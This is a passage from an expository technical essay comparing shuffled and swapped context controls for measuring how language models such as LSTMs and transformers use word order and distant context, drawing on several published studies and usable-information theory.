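- If the shuffled context leaves the unit at 1, the difference starts at 1 and *grows* at first, because the value from the shuffled context fades faster than the one from the intact context. It takes about 13 words to fall to half its starting size.

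The authors' explanation is thus possible, but it doesn't by itself predict shorter timescales under shuffling. The shuffled context has the same words as the intact one, so a unit that responds to words at all would probably have the same sign after both. This makes the second case at least as likely as the first.

Averaging could also produce the pattern. The researchers average the activation difference over many sentences before they fit a curve, so sentences with large differences count for more. Suppose a unit keeps 0.9 of its value per word in half of the sentences and 0.5 in the other half. If a swap changes the unit's value by 1 in every sentence, the average difference halves in a little over two words. If a shuffle changes it by 1 in the 0.5 sentences but only by 0.2 in the 0.9 sentences, the average halves in a little over one word. Each sentence has the same half-life under both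 controls, but the 0.9 sentences count for less in the shuffle average.

### Two more contexts that would separate the explanations

An experiment that separates words from coherence needs two more contexts: the shuffled version of the swapped passage, and a second coherent ordering of the original words. For the sentence about the queen, the full set would be:

| Context before ", and he thanked her…" | Words | Coherent |
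|---|---|---|
| *Shuffled:* about the fisherman storm the warned old queen the | Original | No |
| *Reordered:* The old fisherman warned the queen about the storm | Original | Yes |
| *Swapped:* A young lawyer sold two paintings to the museum | New | Yes |
| *Shuffled swapped:* two museum a sold the lawyer paintings young to | New | No |

The researcher would compare each of these with the intact context and measure the timescale as before. For the units in the disputed subset, the two explanations predict different results:

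| Context compared with the intact one | Timescale if coherence matters | Timescale if lexical content matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Short | Short |
| Reordered | Long | Short |
| Swapped | Long | Long |
| Shuffled swapped | Short | Long |

If coherence matters, the swapped context should have a longer timescale than both the shuffled context and the shuffled swapped context. If lexical content matters, the swapped and shuffled swapped contexts should have similar timescales, both longer than that of the shuffled context. Chien and colleagues have results only for the shuffled and swapped contexts, and both explanations predict a longer timescale for the swapped one.

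Real units could fall between the two columns. If both factors contribute, the shuffled context should have the shortest timescale and the swapped one the longest, with the other two in between. If only the swapped context has a long timescale, the unit needs both new words and coherence to show one.

The researcher can easily make the shuffled swapped context by shuffling the same 30 passages that served as swapped contexts. Each passage then has a shuffled version with identical words, so any difference in timescale between the two must come from word order.

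The reordered context is harder to find. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* reports that the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged into a phrase with substantially different information. The example works only because queens and fishermen can both give warnings. If it used "sold" and "paintings" instead, its words could not be rearranged into a second sensible sentence. Few of the 77 sentences from *Anna Karenina* are likely to allow such a rearrangement.

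The researcher could get around this in two ways. One is to write sentences for the purpose, as Lakretz and colleagues did when they generated 600 sentences per condition from fixed lists of nouns, verbs and other words. The other is to reorder the original words without changing the meaning, as in "About the storm the queen warned the old fisherman". That sentence is still coherent, so it works for the comparison in the table, although it can't show whether the unit depends on who warned whom. The iterative shuffling procedure, which searches for the ordering to which a language model assigns the highest probability, could help produce candidates. It will often return the original sentence, so the researcher would have to take the most probable ordering that differs from it.

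### Measuring the size of the difference, and what it contains

Testing more contexts would not help with most units if the researcher still measured only timescales. For example, shuffling the leaky unit's swapped context to (−1, 0, −1, 0) leaves the unit at −1.312, which is 3.824 away from the intact value. Reordering the original words as (0, 1, 2, 0) leaves it at 2.24, which is 0.272 away. The differences for all four contexts halve in 3.1 words, but the two contexts with new words change the unit by about 4, while the two with the original words change it by less than 0.7. The researcher can therefore tell from the sizes of the differences that this unit depends mostly on which words occurred, which is what Chien and colleagues wanted to know.

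A tally would show no difference after either rearrangement of the original words. The unit that tracks who warned whom would differ by 2 after the reordered context, where the roles are reversed, and by 1 after the other three. These patterns are easy to tell apart, and the researchers already had the necessary activation differences, taken at the start of the shared segment, for two of the four contexts. Units vary in how much their values normally move, so each difference should be divided by the unit's usual variation or by its difference between two unrelated contexts.

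Other researchers have measured how large the effect of word order is. Barenholtz measures the gap between the intact and shuffled conditions at each of 12 context lengths, from 0 to 1,024 tokens, with the same words in both conditions. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how heavily a model relies on general word frequencies at each position in a text. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, this reliance fell towards a plateau as coherent context accumulated, but stayed high at every position when the tokens of the same 200 passages were in random order. Both versions contained the same words, so the gap must come from their arrangement. These models are transformers, though, so the result is not direct evidence about units in an LSTM.

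The size of a difference still does not show what information it reflects. In the leaky unit, a difference of 0.688 comes from recency alone, and a unit that tracks grammar could easily produce the same number. A researcher can check whether a unit carries a particular piece of information by training a simple classifier to recover it from the unit's values, then testing the classifier on new sentences. For example, the researcher could train it to distinguish "the queen warned the fisherman" from "the fisherman warned the queen".

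*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) used this approach and found that models trained on shuffled text still represent word order. With 2,000 or more training examples, simple linear classifiers recovered information about the natural order of words from these models' representations with high accuracy, as they did for a model trained on normal text. The classifiers did little better than chance on a model that had no position signal.

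A classifier can also track one piece of information through a sentence. Lakretz and colleagues trained one to recover whether the subject was singular or plural from the LSTM's activity at the subject, then applied it at later words. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the classifier stayed accurate throughout when it used either of the two number units. When it used all the other units instead, it worked for a few words and then gave the wrong answer at "cars", because those units had switched to the number of the latest noun. An activation difference would register a change in both cases, but it would not show whether the units still encoded the subject's number.

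## What do the two controls show when the measure is next-word prediction?

In two studies that applied both controls to normally trained models, the order of words affected the loss only near the predicted word, while their identity mattered from further away. In an LSTM, order stopped mattering after about 50 words. In a transformer that could process 8,192 tokens, neither order nor identity made much difference to the average loss beyond about 2,000 tokens, though both mattered for certain kinds of token. A 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B suggests that newer models benefit slightly from word order at greater distances than the LSTM did, but the study used only shuffling.

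### The gap between the shuffling and swapping curves

Suppose a researcher leaves the last 50 words of the context alone and shuffles everything before them. If the loss stays the same, the model might be using the distant words without regard to their order, or it might not be using them at all. To find out which, the researcher swaps the same stretch for another passage. If the loss is 4.00 with the intact context, 4.00 with the shuffled one and 4.06 with the swapped one, the distant words matter but their order doesn't. (A rise of 0.06 in the loss is a rise of about 6% in perplexity.)

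Researchers repeat this with the alteration starting at different distances and plot one curve for shuffling and one for swapping. Both curves normally fall towards the intact loss as the alteration moves further back. Where the shuffling curve has reached the intact loss and the swapping curve is still above it, there is evidence that the model uses the words' identity but not their order.

| Loss after shuffling | Loss after swapping | Usual interpretation |
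|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model does not use these words |
| Unchanged | Higher | It uses which words occur, but not their order |
| Higher | Higher still | It uses both |
| Higher | Higher, but less than after shuffling | None that fits the simple scheme |

Deleting the distant words would be simpler, but Wald points out that a shorter context can also change the loss because the text starts at a different point and because of how the model handles positions. Shuffled and swapped contexts of equal length avoid this problem. The gap in loss between them still combines two effects, because a swap removes helpful words and may also add misleading ones.

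### Fifty words in an LSTM

Khandelwal and colleagues introduced this comparison. They trained a three-layer LSTM separately on the Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million words of Wikipedia). They altered the context only at test time and averaged results over three models trained from different random starting points.

They first shortened the context to see how much of it the model used. Perplexity came within 1% of its full-context value at about 150 words on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. A 300-word context therefore contains nearly everything the model can use, and they shuffled and replaced words within that range.

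The test of local order shuffled or reversed a window of 20 words, about the length of a sentence, and moved the window back step by step. The loss rose sharply when the window covered the most recent 20 words and far less when it was further back. The test of global order shuffled or reversed everything from a given distance back to the 300th word before the predicted word. This had no effect as long as the nearest 50 words were intact.

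Replacing the same distant words with a random sequence of equal length from the training text raised the loss more than shuffling them did. This was true for words more than 50 words before the predicted word, so the model was still using those words but not their order.

Khandelwal and colleagues explain the two limits by saying that word order matters within the latest sentence and sentence order matters across the last two or three. But distance could also explain why the second limit is longer. If a global shuffle starts 20 words back, a word that was 21 words away can end up 300 words away, where the LSTM hardly uses it. A shuffle within a 20-word window can't move any word more than 19 places. A global shuffle that starts 20 to 50 words back may therefore raise the loss simply because it moves useful words too far away for the LSTM to make much use of them.

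The researchers describe their losses as upper bounds, since a model trained on altered contexts would probably handle them better. This makes the size of the effect within 50 words uncertain. It matters less for the flat part of the shuffling curve, because even an unfamiliar jumble of words left the loss unchanged there.

### What the LSTM takes from distant words

Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the LSTM mostly uses distant words as a guide to the topic. On the Penn Treebank, removing all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five words back raised perplexity by about 65%. Removing the same number of random words raised it by 17%. Removing the function words, such as "the" and "of", raised it by about 15%, roughly as much as removing random words. Beyond 20 words, only the content words had a sizeable effect.

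The LSTM could also have been remembering particular words to repeat them. To test this, the researchers looked at target words whose only earlier occurrences in the context were more than 50 words back. Removing just those occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, while removing all the distant context raised it by 12%. The other distant words were therefore more useful than the earlier occurrence of the target. The word "fisherman" a hundred words back can make "boat" or "island" more likely, whether the fisherman gave the warning or received it.

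For target words that had occurred within the last 50 words, however, removing those occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, compared with 3.5% for removing all the distant context. Replacing the occurrences with other words raised it by up to 14%. When the target word had occurred only in the distant context, replacing it there made almost no difference.

The value of distant context also depends on the word being predicted. Context beyond 50 words made no difference for words that appeared at least 800 times in the training text, but predicting rarer words required more than 200 words of context. Most words in ordinary text are common, so the gap in average loss could be small even if the gap for rare words is larger.

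### Two thousand tokens in a transformer

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) applied both controls to the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and a context of up to 8,192 tokens. To save computation, most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens. Its top two layers also cluster tokens by content, and a token can attend to distant tokens in its own cluster.

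The test text came from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. The researchers measured perplexity on about 220,000 target tokens, taking ten near the end of each input. They either shuffled the first tokens of the input, which are farthest from the targets, or replaced them with an equally long sequence from another book. Each result is an average over five runs.

As long as the nearest 2,000 tokens were intact, neither shuffling nor replacing the more distant text had much effect on overall perplexity. Replacement always gave a higher perplexity than shuffling, which is the usual direction, but the gap was very small. Shuffling the distant text even gave a slightly lower perplexity than leaving it intact.

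The paper doesn't explain why shuffling helped, but another of its results suggests a possible reason. For rare tokens, perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 as the researchers extended the intact context from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, then rose back to 1,200 as they extended it further. Sun and colleagues suggest that the additional text may confuse the model. If so, shuffling might make that text less distracting.

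Distant context did matter for two groups of tokens, although the overall result doesn't show it. One group consists of about 22,000 target tokens that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back. Shuffling 6,000 tokens of context raised their perplexity to 172, and replacing the same number with text from another book raised it to 174. These differ by only about 1%, even though the shuffled context still contains the earlier occurrence and text from another book often doesn't.

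The other group consists of the later pieces of split words. For example, the model's vocabulary divides "Trocadero" into "Tro", "cade" and "ro", and the last two count as later pieces. For about 5,100 such tokens, perplexity was 3.8 after shuffling and 3.7 after replacement. This is the reversal in the last row of the table above, which Sun and colleagues report but do not explain.

The reversal may be a result of shuffling tokens rather than whole words, which could leave "Tro", "cade" and "ro" thousands of tokens apart. The swapped context contains different words, but their pieces are still together. If the model predicts "cade" partly by looking at what followed "Tro" earlier, the shuffled context could lead it to the wrong piece. Shuffling whole words would test this explanation. If the reversal disappeared, the cause would be splitting up words rather than losing sentence structure.

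The reversal is also small. The reported values, 3.8 and 3.7, are rounded, so the unrounded values could be almost equal or nearly 0.2 apart. On a logarithmic scale, the reported difference (0.027) is still larger than the difference between 174 and 172 (0.012).

Sun and colleagues also tested the use of word order without shuffling the text. They pasted a copy of the target sequence into the context at various distances. The model gave the target a very low perplexity if the copy was within the previous 512 tokens, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens back didn't help. This supports the claim that the model doesn't use the order of distant text, and it avoids the objection that shuffled text is unfamiliar to the model.

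The choice of books also affects the average. Of the 49 labelled books, 31 were discontinuous works such as magazines and short-story collections. Perplexity on continuous books and on fiction kept falling until the context reached about 5,000 tokens. A test set containing only novels would probably have shown more use of distant context.

### Why the average says little about distant words

Most next words are predictable from nearby text, so even a model that uses distant context well gains little from it on average. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Short-Context Dominance* with LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. They gave a model the last 32 tokens of a text, which could be up to 7,000 tokens long, and lengthened the context until the model confidently predicted the actual next token. For 75–80% of the texts, 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

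This share applies only to tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently from the full context. It may differ for harder tokens, which the researchers excluded. Still, either control can have a large effect on a few tokens while barely changing the average loss. If an altered context raises the loss by 0.4 on one token in twenty and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by 0.02, which raises perplexity by about 2%. Khandelwal and colleagues treated differences of 1–2% as negligible when they measured how much context their LSTM used.

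Later models seem to gain more from distant text than the Routing Transformer did. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested contexts of 2,000 to 64,000 tokens and found that many tokens benefited from the longer context. Content words and the first pieces of words benefited most, whereas in the Routing Transformer the benefit was clearest for later pieces. The paper also suggests that longer contexts may make models overconfident, which could explain some of the fall in perplexity.

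### Word order at up to 1,024 tokens

Barenholtz uses the gap between an intact context and a fully shuffled one to measure how the cost of shuffling grows with context length. The target is a passage of 30 tokens from the middle of each document, and from one token upwards the context doubles in length at each step. Let G(c) be the shuffled perplexity minus the intact perplexity at context length c. The "contextual persistence function" is then equivalent to

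P(d) = (G(c₂) − G(c₁)) / (c₂ − c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are neighbouring context lengths and d = √(c₁c₂), their geometric mean, is the midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale. P(d) is thus the amount by which the cost of shuffling grows per additional token.

With Llama-3.1-8B, P(d) was positive at every distance from about 11 to 724 tokens in ten text collections from six language families. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, with a mean exponent of 1.04 (standard deviation 0.15). An exponent of 1 would mean that G grows by the same amount every time the context doubles. The mean exponent is 1.18 if log perplexity replaces perplexity. Mistral-7B showed the same general pattern. P(d) was close to zero for sequences of random tokens.

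The main analysis used one random order for each target and context length. As a check, Barenholtz drew 20 orders for up to 26 documents in each of nine collections and averaged the shuffled perplexities. The mean exponent was again 1.04, so the general result doesn't depend on which random order was drawn. Results for individual collections were less stable. For French TED talks, the exponent changed from 1.43 with one order to 1.16 with the average of 20. For German TED talks, the share of variance that the fitted law explains rose from 66% to 97%.

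P(d) doesn't show by itself that the order of words 700 tokens back still matters. Suppose the intact perplexity falls from 20 to 19 as the context grows from 256 to 512 tokens, while the shuffled perplexity stays at 60. The gap between them grows from 40 to 41, so P(d) is positive. But the intact perplexity might have fallen only because the additional text mentions a name that recurs in the target, in which case the order of that text would be irrelevant. The shuffled context contains the name too, but the model may be unable to use it because the shuffle has also scrambled the nearest words. The constant shuffled perplexity in this example is realistic, since Barenholtz reports that additional shuffled context contributed almost nothing at long range.

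Barenholtz's second measure, Q(d), is closer to what Khandelwal and colleagues did. For this measure, Barenholtz shuffles only one band of the context, such as the tokens between 512 and 1,024 back, and leaves everything nearer intact. Q(d) was also positive at every distance, but it fell faster, with an exponent of about 1.3. Between 23 and 724 tokens, that means a fall to about 1/90 of the starting value, compared with about 1/37 for an exponent of 1.04. Barenholtz concludes that the internal order of distant passages contributes only at short range, and that the long tail of P(d) comes from their content as part of an ordered whole.

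The band shuffle is the better evidence on distant word order. It suggests that Llama-3.1-8B has no sharp limit like the LSTM's 50 words, although part of the effect could occur because a scrambled band is unfamiliar to the model.

Without a swapped condition, the study can't show how much the identity of the words contributes. The nearest substitute is an experiment that removed one sentence at a time. About 90% of sentences within the last 32 tokens improved the prediction, compared with 55–60% of those more than 500 tokens back. If distant sentences had no effect, random variation would make about half of them appear helpful, so 55–60% is only modest evidence that they matter.

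### Both controls on newer models

No study seems to have combined shuffling with coherent swapping at different distances in a current large model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It compares shuffling a window of tokens with replacing individual tokens by random ones from the vocabulary, in four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 on unaltered Wikipedia text. Altering 30% of the tokens raised the loss to 6.02 with shuffling and 8.57 with random replacement.

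This result doesn't isolate the effect of word identity, although it looks like the usual gap. Random tokens also destroy coherence, and the researchers scattered them through the text but shuffled only a single window. If the loss includes the altered tokens, it also reflects how hard random tokens are to predict. The experiment doesn't separate distant from recent context either.

A gap in a newer model could also have a simpler cause than topic. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models assign a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the context. Before the question of where Greece is located, a sentence about Japan being in Asia made "Asia" more likely, and even a single random word, "Promotion", became more likely after appearing in the context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as

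Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

which is the change in the log probability of a word w when the context c comes before the question q. The hypothesis is that this change is positive on average for every word in c.

A shuffled context contains all the original words, which often recur later in the same text, and it would raise their probability. A swapped context would raise the probability of other words. This alone could produce a gap between the two curves, even in a model that takes nothing else from distant text. Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM depended little on distant repetitions, but a transformer may depend on them more. A researcher could check by computing the gap separately for target words that occur in the altered stretch and for those that don't.

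### Why unchanged loss does not mean an unchanged hidden state

A loss curve can stay flat even when the model's predictions change, because increases in loss on some words can offset decreases on others. Suppose the model assigns the next two words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 after the intact context, and 0.1 and 0.2 after the shuffled one. The average loss is 1.96 in both cases. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes a similar problem in question answering, where adding irrelevant text to the question flips individual answers in ways that overall accuracy does not show.

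Vakilian and colleagues ran a second test that also measures changes in the probability of words that did not come next. They lengthened the context until the model's whole next-token distribution was close to the one it produced from the full context. This generally took more context than predicting the actual next token did. Under the stricter of their two thresholds, a sizeable group of texts, especially shorter ones, needed nearly the full context. When two contexts produce different distributions, the model's hidden states must also differ.

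Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result for transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Two different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The proof assumes random initial weights, training by gradient descent and smooth components. Two inputs would share a state only for a vanishingly small set of weights, and training does not lead a model into that set. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two inputs with the same state.

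An intact context and a shuffled one are different inputs, so they almost surely produce different states even where the loss is identical. But the theorem does not establish how large the difference is or whether the model uses it. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct the exact input, including its order, but their algorithm needs the states at every position. The last state alone is enough in principle, but they have no efficient method for recovering the input from it.

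Information in the context can also be irrelevant to the next word but matter much later. Sun and colleagues found an example in the novel *Keith of the Border*, where the Routing Transformer had to predict the "V" in the heading "Chapter V". The previous heading, "Chapter IV", was 2,300 tokens back. When they changed it to "Chapter V", the loss on the later heading's "V" rose by more than 10. The change probably made little difference to the loss on most of the words in between.

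## Does a shuffled context lose information, or is it only unfamiliar to the model?

A shuffled context can both lose information and be unfamiliar to the model, and testing only an ordinary model can't show how much each effect contributes to the damage. O'Connor and Andreas separated the two by training a new transformer on each kind of altered context. Even then, randomly shuffling all the words of a 512-token context removed 41% of its contribution to predicting the next 256 tokens, and 84% of its contribution to predicting the 256 after those. Word order therefore carries information that a transformer can use. But the context's contribution was small to begin with, and retraining can't show what an ordinary model's hidden state contains.

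### How strange input can raise the loss

A model trained on ordinary text has processed almost nothing like "about the fisherman storm the warned old queen the". If the loss on ", and he thanked her" is higher after this context, the model may have needed the original order to predict those words, or it may make worse predictions after unfamiliar input.

Suppose a model predicts the next word from the topic alone, and works out the topic from the nouns. It recognises nouns partly by the words before them, such as "the" and "old", which works well on ordinary text. In the shuffled context, "the" comes before "warned", so the model might treat "warned" as a noun, and it might miss "storm", which now follows "fisherman". Its loss would rise even though the context still contains every word that indicates the topic.

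There is some evidence that models process shuffled text differently from normal text. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports a mismatch between fine-tuning a model on shuffled sentences and testing it on normal ones, and attributes this to the model representing the two kinds of sentence very differently.

Khandelwal and colleagues called their losses upper bounds because they knew about the mismatch between training and test. They accepted it as "a necessary part of experiment design" because they wanted to know what an LSTM uses after standard training.

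Unfamiliarity affects shuffling much more than swapping, because a swapped context is ordinary text and is unusual only where it joins the shared segment. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain a result in which shuffling harms the model's predictions more than swapping does. It is unlikely to explain the opposite result, which the LSTM showed beyond 50 words, because it should make the shuffle look worse.

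Barenholtz didn't retrain Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, so the objection applies to those results too. The study's control with random tokens doesn't rule it out. Perplexity on the random sequences fell as the context grew, although the earlier tokens gave no information about which one came next. Presumably the models adjusted to the kind of text. Shuffling barely changed this fall, so P(d), the measure of how much order contributes, was near zero.

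But a random sequence is as unfamiliar to the model before the shuffle as after it, so any effect of unfamiliarity on perplexity cancels out when one perplexity is subtracted from the other. In natural text, only the shuffled version is unfamiliar, so the effect remains in the difference. P(d) would therefore be near zero for random tokens even if its value for natural text came entirely from unfamiliarity.

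### Usable information

O'Connor and Andreas based their answer on the concept of *usable information*, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Usable information includes only what a given family of predictors can extract, whereas classical information theory ignores how hard the information is to extract. For example, an encrypted message about an opponent's plans contains a great deal of information about those plans in the classical sense, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it.

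Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, set out the definition. Let V be the family of predictors, for example all the models that one network design can become with different weights. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H(Y) the lowest they can achieve without X. The usable information that X contains about Y is then

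I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Researchers estimate H(Y | X) by training a model on inputs of the same kind as X and measuring its loss on new examples. If X is a shuffled context, they have to train the model on shuffled contexts. The model can then learn to use the information that remains after shuffling, and unfamiliarity should no longer raise the loss.

O'Connor and Andreas wanted to know what share of the usable information in a stretch of context an alteration removes. They call this the ablated information. In terms of losses, it is

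A = (L_altered − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact)

L_none is the loss of a model trained without the stretch, L_intact is the loss of a model trained with the original stretch, and L_altered is the loss of a model trained with the altered stretch. The denominator is the intact stretch's contribution, and the numerator is the part of that contribution that altering the stretch removes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss is 3.50 without the stretch and 3.40 with it. A model trained on shuffled versions has a loss of 3.43, so A = (3.43 − 3.40) / (3.50 − 3.40) = 30%. If the ordinary model is given the shuffled context instead, its loss rises to 3.52. The same formula would then give 120%, which would mean the shuffled words are worse than no words, even though they preserve 70% of the benefit for a model that has learned to use them. Only 0.03 of the ordinary model's 0.12 increase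 in loss reflects lost information.

With retraining, A should not exceed 100%, because a model can learn to ignore a useless context. A swap with unrelated text would almost automatically give an A near 100%, because the model would learn that this part of its input never helps. A can also be negative in principle, since some transformations, such as decryption, make information easier to extract. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore warn against treating the usable information in the intact input as an upper limit.

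### What the retrained transformers lost

O'Connor and Andreas trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words from Wikipedia. They altered a stretch of 512 tokens, left the text after it intact, and measured the loss separately on the next 256 tokens and the 256 after those. The table gives the share of usable information that each alteration removed.

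| Alteration of the 512 tokens | Next 256 tokens | The 256 after those |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | 17% | 14% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 31% | 50% |
| All words in random order | 41% | 84% |
| Swapped for the preceding 512 tokens of the same document | 55% | 69% |

In the nearer group, the swap hurts prediction more than any of the shuffles. In the farther group, shuffling all the words hurts prediction more than the swap. Whether transformers depend more on words or on their order therefore differs between the two groups.

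The swap is also unusually mild. An article about a storm at sea is probably still about the storm 512 tokens earlier, and many of the same names will occur in both passages. The 55% is what the model loses when it gets the earlier passage instead of the right one, and the remaining 45% is what the earlier passage can still supply. These percentages can't be compared directly with results from swaps that use text from another book, such as Sun and colleagues'.

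The paper doesn't settle why the ranking of the two reverses. Possibly the intact text after the altered stretch already supplies most of the topic's vocabulary. A target in the farther group has at least 256 tokens of intact text before it, so shuffled earlier words would add little, while coherent text from the same article might still supply facts in usable form.

Grammar seems to explain little of the 84%. According to the paper's abstract, shuffling words within their sentences removed less than 15% of the usable information at both distances, even though it destroys most grammatical relations. Putting the sentences in random order removed 14% in the farther group. The large loss appears only when words from different sentences mix. In distant text, the model may therefore rely more on which words occur together in a sentence than on their order. Deleting every word except the nouns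 also removed less than 15%, which fits this idea, because a sentence reduced to "Queen fisherman storm" keeps its nouns together even though it no longer shows who warned whom.

Barenholtz found a similar pattern without retraining. Sentence order contributed almost nothing beyond about 100 tokens, while scrambling all the tokens did additional harm to prediction even at long range. In this experiment, the additional harm could come from unfamiliarity, because reordered sentences look much more like ordinary text than scrambled tokens do. The gap between 14% and 84% in the retrained transformers makes it unlikely that unfamiliarity is the whole explanation.

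Even the fully shuffled contexts kept some order, because O'Connor and Andreas shuffled whole words rather than tokens. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* reports that shuffling before tokenization preserves more information about order than shuffling afterwards. Shuffling individual tokens might therefore have removed more than 84%.

### Large shares of a small gain

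In O'Connor and Andreas's experiments, extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens cut perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats. The altered stretch contributes roughly this much to the nearer group, whose targets have up to 256 tokens of context without it and up to 768 with it. Shuffling all the words removes 41% of this gain, or about 0.017 nats, which raises perplexity by 1.7%. Putting the sentences in random order raises it by about 0.7%.

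There are theoretical grounds to expect a small gain. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a 2018 result by Sharan and colleagues that if the past of a text shares only limited information with its future, the average benefit of ever longer contexts must become marginal.

The gain is also likely to be smaller for the farther group, which already has at least 256 tokens of intact context, so the rise from 41% to 84% needn't mean that word order matters more at a distance. If the stretch contributed 0.04 nats to the nearer group and 0.02 to the farther one, shuffling would remove about 0.017 nats of that gain in both. Comparisons within a column of the table are safer, because every percentage in a column has the same denominator. The reversal between shuffling and swapping rests on comparisons within columns, so the smaller gain can't explain it.

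However, the percentages have small denominators, so they are sensitive to how well each model was trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated usable information for several models over ten passes through a dataset. As the models overfitted, they became less certain of the right answers, so the estimates fell even though accuracy declined only slightly. If one of O'Connor and Andreas's models ended up 0.005 nats worse than it could have been, its figure for the nearer group would be about 12 percentage points too high. The difference between 17% and 14% for sentence order is therefore too small to interpret, but training is unlikely to explain the difference between 14% and 84%.

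The contexts are short by current standards. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* mentions earlier studies in which perplexity kept falling as the context grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. No one seems to have repeated the retraining experiment at such lengths, where each condition would require another expensive training run.

### The same alterations without retraining

O'Connor and Andreas also ran the older kind of test, in which a single ordinary model processes all the altered contexts. A missing context can also be unfamiliar to the model, so during training they sometimes replaced the first 512 tokens with padding, which carries no information. This taught the model to predict without those tokens.

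In the nearer group, the least damaging changes were small rearrangements, such as shuffling words within groups of three. Deleting whole classes of words had a large effect, although the retrained models lost little when only the nouns remained. The two methods produce very different results for the same alteration because a string of bare nouns, such as "queen fisherman storm", is unfamiliar to the ordinary model, while a model trained on such strings learns that they are a fairly good guide to what comes next.

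Later summaries sometimes lose this distinction. *Lost in the Middle* describes O'Connor and Andreas as finding that many operations that destroy information had marginal effects on the predictions of transformer language models. This wording suggests that they altered the input of an already trained model and its predictions barely changed. When they did this with deletions, they found nearly the opposite. The deletions had marginal effects only after a new model was trained on the text that remained.

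### Why the LSTM result can still be right

Shuffling text more than 50 words back had no effect on the loss of Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM, whereas shuffling text at least 256 tokens before the target removed 84% of the usable information that O'Connor and Andreas's transformers got from it. These results hardly conflict, because the LSTM made almost no use of text that far back, so shuffling it could remove almost nothing.

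The studies also use different measures. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the change in loss itself, and they ignored perplexity differences of 1–2% when estimating how much context the LSTM used. Many of the effects that O'Connor and Andreas report as large percentages would fall within that margin.

The difference in architecture may also contribute, since a transformer can attend directly to a distant word and an LSTM can't, but it isn't a sufficient explanation by itself. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports an evaluation-only test of a transformer on WikiText-103 and a collection of books. The researchers shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token sequence and measured the probability the model assigned to each of the remaining 256. The change was minimal for tokens more than 50 positions after the shuffled part. So a transformer trained on the same Wikipedia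 collection gave much the same result as the LSTM when tested in the same way. An effect of one or two per cent could easily look minimal in such a test.

Retraining can't directly explain the larger order effect either. A model trained on shuffled contexts should have a lower loss on them than an ordinary model does, so retraining should shrink the absolute increase in loss from shuffling. The effect looks large because that increase is divided by a small gain.

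The amount of training text could also matter. The LSTM learned from about 1 or 2 million words and the transformers from about 100 million. Patterns in the order of distant words are probably rare, so a model may need a lot of text to learn them. Nobody seems to have trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text and retrained both on shuffled contexts, which would show how much of the difference in results comes from the architecture.

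### What retraining says about an ordinary model

Retraining replaces the model the researcher wanted to understand with a new one. What the researcher can conclude about the original model depends on how much information shuffling removes.

If A is clearly positive, such as 84%, that is evidence that the ordinary model uses something about token order that the shuffle destroys, as long as both models are trained about equally well. If the ordinary model's predictions didn't depend on the order of the 512 tokens, its loss would be the same with shuffled contexts as with intact ones. A model trained on shuffled contexts should then do at least as well, and A would be zero or below.

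A small loss after retraining doesn't show that the ordinary model makes little use of word order. The ordinary model might rely heavily on order while the retrained model gets the same information from the words alone. For example, "The queen warned the old fisherman" and a list of its nouns may be equally useful for predicting that a boat comes up later, but a model trained on ordinary text may still use the grammar to make that prediction.

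Ethayarajh and colleagues provide a clear case. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, on pairs of sentences from a dataset called SNLI. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then fine-tuned another copy on the same pairs with the tokens in random order. This is the average usable information about the right answer, in bits:

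| Right answer | Both sentences, normal order | Both sentences, shuffled | Second sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 |

Shuffling removes only 5–8% of the information, although whether one sentence follows from another often depends on who did what to whom. A model can get about half of the information from the second sentence alone (last column), so the dataset must contain giveaways, which may explain why shuffling removes so little. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore treat the result as a fact about the dataset. It doesn't show that BERT ignores word order after fine-tuning on the original pairs.

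To find out which single words matter with this method, they would have had to fine-tune a new model for every word in the vocabulary. Because that would take so much compute, they instead deleted words from the input of one trained model, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar input.

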